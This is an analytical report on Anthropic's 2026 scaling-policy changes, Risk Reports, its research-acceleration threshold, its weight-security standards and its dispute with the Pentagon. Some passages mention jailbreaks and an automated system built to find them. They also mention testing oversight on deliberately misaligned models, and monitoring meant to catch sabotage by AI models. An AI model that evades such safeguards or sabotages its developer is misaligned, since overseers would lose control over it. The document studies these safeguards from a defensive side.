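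A Risk Report covers Anthropic's public models and its riskier internal ones. The company has to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The trustees can therefore block a decision that relies on this argument, which is the excuse a company under competitive pressure is most likely to use.

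Several rules in the current policy make a breach easier to notice. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also promises not to impose contracts that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's exit agreements had discouraged the Superalignment researchers from doing so.

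Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and later that month it allowed the trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

One promise to delay survives in an appendix, for the case in which Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors.

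### The argument for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic said that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

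The policy had also assumed that governments would act as the danger became clearer, and Anthropic thought they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels might be impossible without government help. It could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, gave a fuller and more candid defence. He had helped to devise policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, the non-profit evaluator, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. (He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so he has a large financial interest in its success.)

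In Karnofsky's view, the promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Its staff generally understood that crossing them would require protecting the model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years. Anyone at Anthropic who assessed a borderline model therefore knew that finding it over the threshold might stop the company's main work.

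This is a serious problem for the earlier condition that a company keeps a promise if G ≤ q × C, which treats the penalty, C, and the chance of detection, q, as independent. If the company judges its own models, a more severe consequence can make it less likely to reach the finding that triggers that consequence. A rule that requires a pause and is applied in one borderline case out of ten may do less good than a rule that requires moderate safeguards and is applied in nine. Having an outsider judge the models would also solve this problem, so Karnofsky's argument is as much against companies assessing themselves as against promising to pause.

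Karnofsky also argued that a pause by one company could make things worse. Less careful companies close behind Anthropic would treat the pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He expected that a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded in the political climate of early 2026. He accepted that pausing alone might one day be right but doubted that anyone could write down the circumstances in advance.

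Finally, Karnofsky said the policy was never mainly about pausing. He had wanted it to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks. The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Several departments with other priorities had to install them, keep them fast, handle customers' complaints and decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort.

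### The argument that Anthropic broke its word

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the policy very differently. One said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold them to it. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepted that readers could easily think the policy was a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He suspected the claims about careers were partly true, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised them what.

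The written record partly supports both sides. Karnofsky publicly discussed escape clauses before he joined Anthropic, but in the same writing he described if-then commitments as including delays to development or deployment where necessary. The 2024 policy had a plain commitment at the beginning and the broad exception in a footnote.

The critics' more fundamental objection was that a promise commits its maker to nothing if the maker can rewrite it. On this view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came, not on a model's test score. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The trust's appointees did not form a majority of the board until April 2026, two months after Anthropic withdrew the promise.

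Another critic questioned the idea that careful companies must keep up so that careless ones do not win. The critic argued that a developer is careful because of what it does, so one that matches a reckless rival's speed can no longer claim to be the careful one. Another suggestion was that Anthropic could have kept the promise until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky said this would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to make the change before the company was under pressure.

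The critics have the stronger case about credibility. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change, so only fear of embarrassment held the company to its promise. But Karnofsky is right that this fear can be enough to make a company keep its word for a while. Anthropic kept its word on the ASL-3 standard, which it says it met at reasonable cost, and withdrew the promise when it expected the next level to cost far more. This is what the earlier condition predicts for a promise that a company can openly rewrite.

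### How two GovAI researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund say their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt anyone will react as strongly to a Risk Report in which the company admits to high risk and proceeds anyway. They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they valued the new information about internal models.

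They compare three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They prefer the third course, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return.

Williams and Freund still have substantial reservations, because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact, and because other companies may use its example as an excuse to weaken their policies. They would have liked more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals. A similar published minimum might have protected OpenAI's Superalignment team. Such a promise would also have cost Anthropic much less than a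 pause, so the company could have kept it under considerably more competitive pressure.

### How the roadmap's goals fared

By October 2026 Anthropic had closed all of the goals listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), its archive of former goals.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Study how keeping customers' data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
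| Begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of the security projects | 15 May for one project, later moved to 30 September | "Broadly" achieved |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside hackers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

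The jailbreak goal shows how such a target can work. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions about biological weapons against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two to do work that had taken the outsiders weeks or months.

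Under the goal it later retired, Anthropic had planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the principles it publishes for Claude. It did so at first, but stopped doing it routinely after finding nothing that its other checks had missed. It also tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be more useful.

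Anthropic may have been right to stop a check that found nothing. In its policy, Anthropic commits only to "strive to avoid" making goals easier because it cannot meet them. It published the change and its reasons, so outsiders could see that the goal was gone, but they can't tell whether Anthropic dropped it because it couldn't meet it. People will notice if the company misses a roadmap goal, but it loses little by doing so (in the earlier terms, q is high and C is very low).

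### The first Risk Reports

The first Risk Report came out with version 3.0. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted from its own research that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

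Anthropic published the second report, a 186-page document, on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to judge the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of the scale on its best tests.

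Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports. He found a lot of alarming information that Anthropic did not have to reveal, although he had to assume that the company was not leaving out the worst. The disclosure of the classifier gap is weak evidence for Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more honest when an admission doesn't oblige it to stop, since nobody knows what Anthropic would have disclosed under the old policy.

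### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The higher research threshold, which Anthropic had kept, became important within nine months. Under version 3.4, the company meets it in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, if automated research plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration looks likely. The improvement is measured against both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

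Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Twice the normal rate would then be an 81-fold (9²) increase in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the effort does not always bring twice the progress.

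In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted version of that section and published its findings on 5 November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, this would mean about a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. The public statement was literally true, but readers could not tell from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

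METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not. The evidence in METR's broader assessment, published the same day, was too imprecise to settle the matter. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. After reading the assessment and the policy, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

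Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing in the same weeks, and its position changed from one version of the prospectus to the next. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, a judgment it drew from its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not from observations of current models.

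The day before, the company had said in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme. He also thinks there is a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But the public cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and it had redacted forecasts from METR's assessment.

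Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company told the public through a securities filing, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits from investors. This suggests that the listing strengthened the policy in one respect, by attaching a legal penalty to a disclosure that had been voluntary, but it doesn't prove that the company made the disclosure because of the law. On 5 November co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, that the company would publish within weeks its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

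### What the policy required, and what Anthropic did

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy called for the company to carry out its ambitious security projects and to log all critical development work, so that AI could search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also had to assess its models' alignment systematically and be better than outside hackers at finding jailbreaks. Much of this was already on its roadmap. The company had to describe its progress in Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one independent expert body. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

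The policy's separate rule on full outside reviews applies to significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic has concluded cross the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects, and not because it has concluded that a current model crosses it, the company could argue that no current model triggers this rule.

Version 2 would have been more demanding. Its higher research threshold was essentially the same, but crossing it would have required much stronger security or a pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met a threshold to which the promise might have applied. The old policy might still not have forced a pause, since the company could have used the escape clause or argued that no existing model had crossed the threshold. But the timing closely fits Kydland and Prescott's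 account, because Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when it was easy to make, and withdrew it shortly before it would have become expensive to keep.

In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications". On 30 November, Dario Amodei published proposals for AI legislation and announced steps the company was taking on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to move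 staff into security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic did eventually hold back models, although no promise required it to. Karnofsky's supporters can point out that flexibility did not lead to inaction, and critics can reply that the company chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not specify what evidence would change his mind, so nobody outside the company can hold him to that.

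The delay was probably expensive, but the amount is hard to estimate. Anthropic owes about $70bn a year on its computing contracts, or roughly $8bn for six weeks. Most of the chips it pays for could still serve customers or run other research, so the waste would be much smaller, but the delay also postpones revenue from the next model. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. They had been falling the week before, so part of the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the delay.

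Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. In the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has so far adopted on its own. Anthropic has said it may lengthen its wait.

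## A published security standard and what it did to security work

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause but kept its ASL-3 security standard, which took effect in May 2025 and was meant to stop most thieves from copying its model weights. Anthropic had published the standard before needing it, and then had to do the work to meet it. The results show fairly well what a public promise can add to a company's own reasons for protecting its models.

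### Why companies spend too little on protecting weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids most of the expense of building it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studies security policy, cites estimates of $78m for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200m for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that the computing needed to run such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief can also run the copy without the owner's safeguards or monitoring. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that had been among the most capable of its time.

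A company whose model is stolen still has its own copy. Its losses are mainly customers who switch to whoever sells the stolen one, along with embarrassment and legal trouble. If the thief uses the model to build a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Anthropic admitted to a related temptation in July 2023, writing that "it can be tempting to deprioritize security" while everything is going well.

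The standard way to estimate such spending is a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published in 2002. In the model, a company would lose L in a breach, which has probability v if the company spends nothing on security. Each extra dollar of spending lowers that probability by less than the one before, so the company should stop when another dollar would save it only a dollar in expected losses. Gordon and Loeb showed that, under two broad sets of assumptions, the best amount never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss, v × L. Later researchers found other assumptions under which the best amount can exceed this limit, so it is only a rule of thumb.

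In one version of the model, spending z reduces the probability of a breach to v/(1 + az), where a measures how effective the spending is. The company then wants to make the sum of its spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

z + vL/(1 + az)

The sum is smallest when (1 + az)² = vaL, so the best spending is

z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

If vaL is less than 1, the company should spend nothing.

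Suppose that v = 0.2 and a = 0.001, with money in millions of dollars, and that a theft would cost $100bn in total, of which the company would bear $10bn. These inputs are invented. The company would do best to spend about $414m, but if it counted everyone's losses it would spend about $3.5bn.

| Spending | Chance of theft | Company's spending plus its own expected loss | Company's spending plus everyone's expected loss |
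|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $2.0bn | $20.0bn |
| $414m | 14.1% | $1.83bn | $14.6bn |
| $1bn | 10% | $2.0bn | $11.0bn |
| $3.47bn | 4.5% | $3.92bn | $7.9bn |

Publishing a security standard does not change how much it is best for the company to spend on security unless missing the standard adds to the company's own loss. Suppose meeting the standard requires spending $1bn. That would leave the company about $172m worse off than spending $414m, so it will meet the standard only if it expects to lose more than $172m by failing, for instance because customers leave. If it can weaken the standard without losing anything, it will go on spending $414m.

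A penalty that applies only after a theft raises L. If a company that missed its standard would owe another $5bn in damages after a model was stolen, its best level of security spending rises from $414m to $732m.

A standard that required $3.47bn would leave the company about $2.1bn worse off, so the penalty for missing it would have to be about twelve times as large as for the $1bn standard.

### What the ASL-3 standard required

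Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the standard and describes how the company met it. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some employees. Hackers working for states were included only if they used broad methods that did not single out Anthropic.

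The standard did not cover attacks by state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, or by about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This is plausible for a model that mainly helps people with basic scientific training, since a major state has its own weapons experts.

Anthropic had to map likely routes of attack, follow recognised security frameworks, plan independent audits, and keep its models equally secure in partners' data centres. It also expected to need 5–10% of its employees to work on security. Most of these requirements left a lot to judgement, and Anthropic itself decided whether it had met them.

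### The amendment of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard, and later that month put it in force for the release of Claude Opus 4. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an unusually skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

The policy defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has continuous access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The amended standard therefore no longer required protection against the employees who could most easily steal a model.

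Anthropic called the revision minor and said it would keep improving its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. There is a reasonable case for being explicit about a gap the company could not yet close. But the timing suggests that Anthropic did not expect to meet the broader standard by the launch and chose to change the text, which it could do without outside approval, rather than miss its own deadline or delay the model.

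Anthropic also hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the need. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. A company that only wanted to avoid the work could have argued that the model was still below the threshold.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, many of which other security-conscious companies also use. Company laptops now run only approved software. Sensitive changes to code need extra reviews. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires automatically. Requiring a second person's approval offers some protection even against the insiders the standard doesn't cover, since a dishonest employee must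 now persuade or deceive a colleague.

One control, which Anthropic described as more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. It relies on the weights being large, and RAND puts those of frontier models in the terabytes. In a hypothetical theft of two terabytes, copying the weights at a gigabyte per second would take about 33 minutes. At a megabyte per second it would take about 23 days, giving the company far more time to notice and block the traffic.

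The first limits were preliminary, and Anthropic planned to tighten them. It hoped eventually to make an unnoticed theft very difficult even for someone who had already broken into much of its network. For this work, staff also had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which improved their ability to detect attacks. The plans for ASL-3 security controls that Anthropic published in October 2024 did not include these limits, so in this respect the company did more than it had announced.

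It is not clear how well such limits work. RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts it consulted. Some considered limits on data output extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. A company that serves millions of customers online has to let a lot of data out, and an attacker can try to hide stolen data in that traffic.

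At the time of the report, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the expected range. Because the range is a share of staff, the security team has to grow with the company to stay within it. OpenAI instead tied its 2023 promise of computing power to the amount it had on one date. But Anthropic decides which jobs are security-adjacent, and if it had wrongly counted three in every thousand employees as such, the true share would have been below 5%. The share also doesn't measure security spending, which includes equipment, software and outside testers as well as staff.

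Anthropic also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An attacker needs only one way around them, so the number of controls is weak evidence of how hard a theft would be.

### Whether the effort went to the right places

Karnofsky believes the standard prompted a concerted effort across the company and led Anthropic to expand its security capacity more aggressively than it otherwise would have, which he considers good. The standard also made staff concentrate on the model weights and on a handful of measures, such as the limits on outgoing data. He considers these effects mixed, because the same people might have done more good by providing less impressive protection against a broader range of threats.

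Karnofsky adds that staff were confused about whether the standard set a modest goal they could achieve or an ambitious one they could not. Writing a standard in terms of outcomes has this drawback because "highly protected" can describe very different amounts of work.

His verdict is an insider's judgement, and nobody can observe how Anthropic's security would have developed without the standard. A company growing this fast would have hired more security staff anyway. But the claim that the standard directed work towards protecting the weights is easier to believe, because the limits on outgoing data were meant to protect them and Anthropic presented those limits as its most distinctive control.

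The narrow focus on weights matters because algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train, are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that between 2012 and 2023 such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can memorize an insight, so a limit on outgoing data does not stop him. The experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation or at conferences.

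### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave companies and governments the common scale they needed for describing how secure a model is. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop. For each level, they listed the minimum measures a company would probably need, including all the measures of the levels below it.

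| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on data output built into hardware; four independent layers |
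| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; eight independent layers |

Anthropic's numbering resembles RAND's, but the levels are not equivalent. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees, while the amended ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders with access to the weights, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

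Companies don't usually publish their level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. That guess may be out of date.

### Why SL4 became a recommendation

The old version of Anthropic's policy would have required roughly SL4 once its models became dangerous enough, according to Williams and Freund. Since version 3, Anthropic has instead recommended SL4 for the whole industry. In their account, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could relax if its rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

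Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) says developers would probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help well-supported teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate or dramatically accelerate research. For the first kind of model, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it promises only the security projects and record-keeping described earlier.

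Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. By the April text's standard, it should now have roughly SL4 security, but it has not promised to reach that level.

The company argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer's security. If several companies have similar models, a foreign intelligence service can steal from whichever has the weakest security, so SL4 at one company would protect the public less than its price suggests. This argument is weaker for the company with the best model, because a thief who wants that model can't get it elsewhere. Stronger security at the leading company also prevents weaker companies from catching up through theft.

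Besides more money, RAND expects SL4 to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than SL3. Some of its experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The security team would also need the authority to refuse requests from the rest of the company.

### Why SL5 may need a government

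RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to get there. It thought existing products and ordinary industry practice were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 would require protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, new hardware that lets customers use a model without exposing its weights, and hardware suppliers that companies could trust completely.

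States have other advantages that money alone may not buy. They can collect large numbers of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and they can recruit or threaten employees. A company cannot easily vet its staff as a government can, or obtain the intelligence it would need to recognise such attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that protecting insights at the two highest levels might require shielded rooms, limits on researchers' travel and checks on their relationships, and that some of these measures may be impossible without government involvement.

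The experts disagreed about all of this. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's statement is also more than two years old, but Karnofsky still relied on it in February 2026 when he argued that Anthropic could not reach this level of security in time without, in effect, pausing.

This argument is stronger for SL5 than for SL4. RAND called only SL5 impossible, so a company that declines to promise SL4 is mainly weighing cost, speed and what its rivals will do. The April policy blurs this difference. It recommends that models which accelerate research should be safe even from teams backed by "top-tier states", and says this would probably mean SL4. But on RAND's scale, SL4 does not stop those states' top-priority operations.

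### Security goals in the current roadmap

The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap (2026) is to make a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems by 1 July 2027. The company argues that security depends on the weakest point, so it has to get many small things right. In October 2026 it added physical security to the goal because it is building more of its own data centres.

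Anthropic also aims to complete its central records of AI development by 1 January 2027. The records should help catch thieves and saboteurs, including employees and AI models, so the goal covers some of the insider risk that the ASL-3 standard left out.

The more ambitious research has progressed, though not always as planned. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven candidate projects, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles and a system in which even researchers never touch the raw weights. Anthropic chose two others, a trial of how its work would function on isolated networks under extreme security and a method of proving which weights had produced a given output.

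In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of the isolation project by four and a half months and moved staff to the broader improvements. It said it had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. This fits Karnofsky's preference for broad protection over a few impressive measures, and it was probably a better use of the staff's time.

By October the company had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would slow its work. It had also started using some of the necessary controls and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had done little on the physical security that the original goal included. The published update includes no estimate of how much productivity the company expects to lose, which would be the most useful figure for judging whether SL4 or SL5 is practical.

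The second project produced a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from the right weights. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal model traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. The method protects against someone secretly altering or replacing a model but would not stop a thief from copying one.

### What investors gain from security, and what they lose

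Investors have good reasons to want protection against ordinary thieves. They have paid for the weights, and a competitor with a stolen copy could sell the same abilities without the development costs. The $10bn loss in the earlier example would be only about 1% of Anthropic's market value, so even a theft the company could easily survive would justify several hundred million dollars of security. Business customers also expect security certificates, several of which Anthropic already holds. Investors and the public therefore want much the same measures up to about SL3, though investors would stop spending sooner.

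Once a company releases a better model, its investors have less financial reason to protect the old one, because a stolen copy would take fewer of the company's customers. But an old model that can help someone make a weapon is still as dangerous as before. Investors may prefer to protect algorithmic insights, which remain useful for training later models.

The interests of investors and the public diverge more over defence against states. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model for military use may never compete for the company's customers, so investors could lose little from a theft that does the public enormous harm. They would lose more if the state passed the model to its own companies. Stopping such a theft also slows down everyone who works with the weights. Anthropic's recent revenue was about $17bn a quarter, so if security rules slowed the company enough to lose it 1%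 of its sales, it would lose about $680m a year, more than the entire security budget in the invented example.

Investors can also be a security risk. RAND's measures for SL4 include vetting investors, because someone with influence over a company may be able to obtain its secrets. A listed company cannot vet everyone who buys its shares. The founders' majority at Anthropic offers some protection against a hostile buyer. It offers less protection against the cloud companies that own shares and host models, because their influence comes from their data centres. Anthropic requires equivalent security from partners that run its models, so its security depends partly on how well they comply.

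Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, but RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years.

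## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's new policy, which no longer included its promise to pause, took effect on 24 February 2026. That day, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's managers, who had given up the promise to pause that same week, kept their promise on military use and refused. The government then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

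### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But their terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human.

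In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gives a different reason for each. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he said current models were not reliable enough. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so by his reasoning Anthropic could drop this limit as models improve.

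The limits were part of a usage policy that the companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon had accepted by contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used its models. Its managers had already dropped most of the other restrictions, so they could presumably have dropped these two as well. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time. Amodei's public statement added no legal obligation, but it made a retreat far more embarrassing.

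### The government's response and its case

Hegseth had threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this included the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, which also work for the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation on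 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier making the decision. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

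This argument is serious because voters can replace a president and Congress can tighten surveillance law, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. A commander also can't rely on a tool if using it may require a call to the manufacturer during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He says that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

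The argument supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. It is a much weaker case for stopping a military contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
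|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Risk from a supplier, whatever its motive |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

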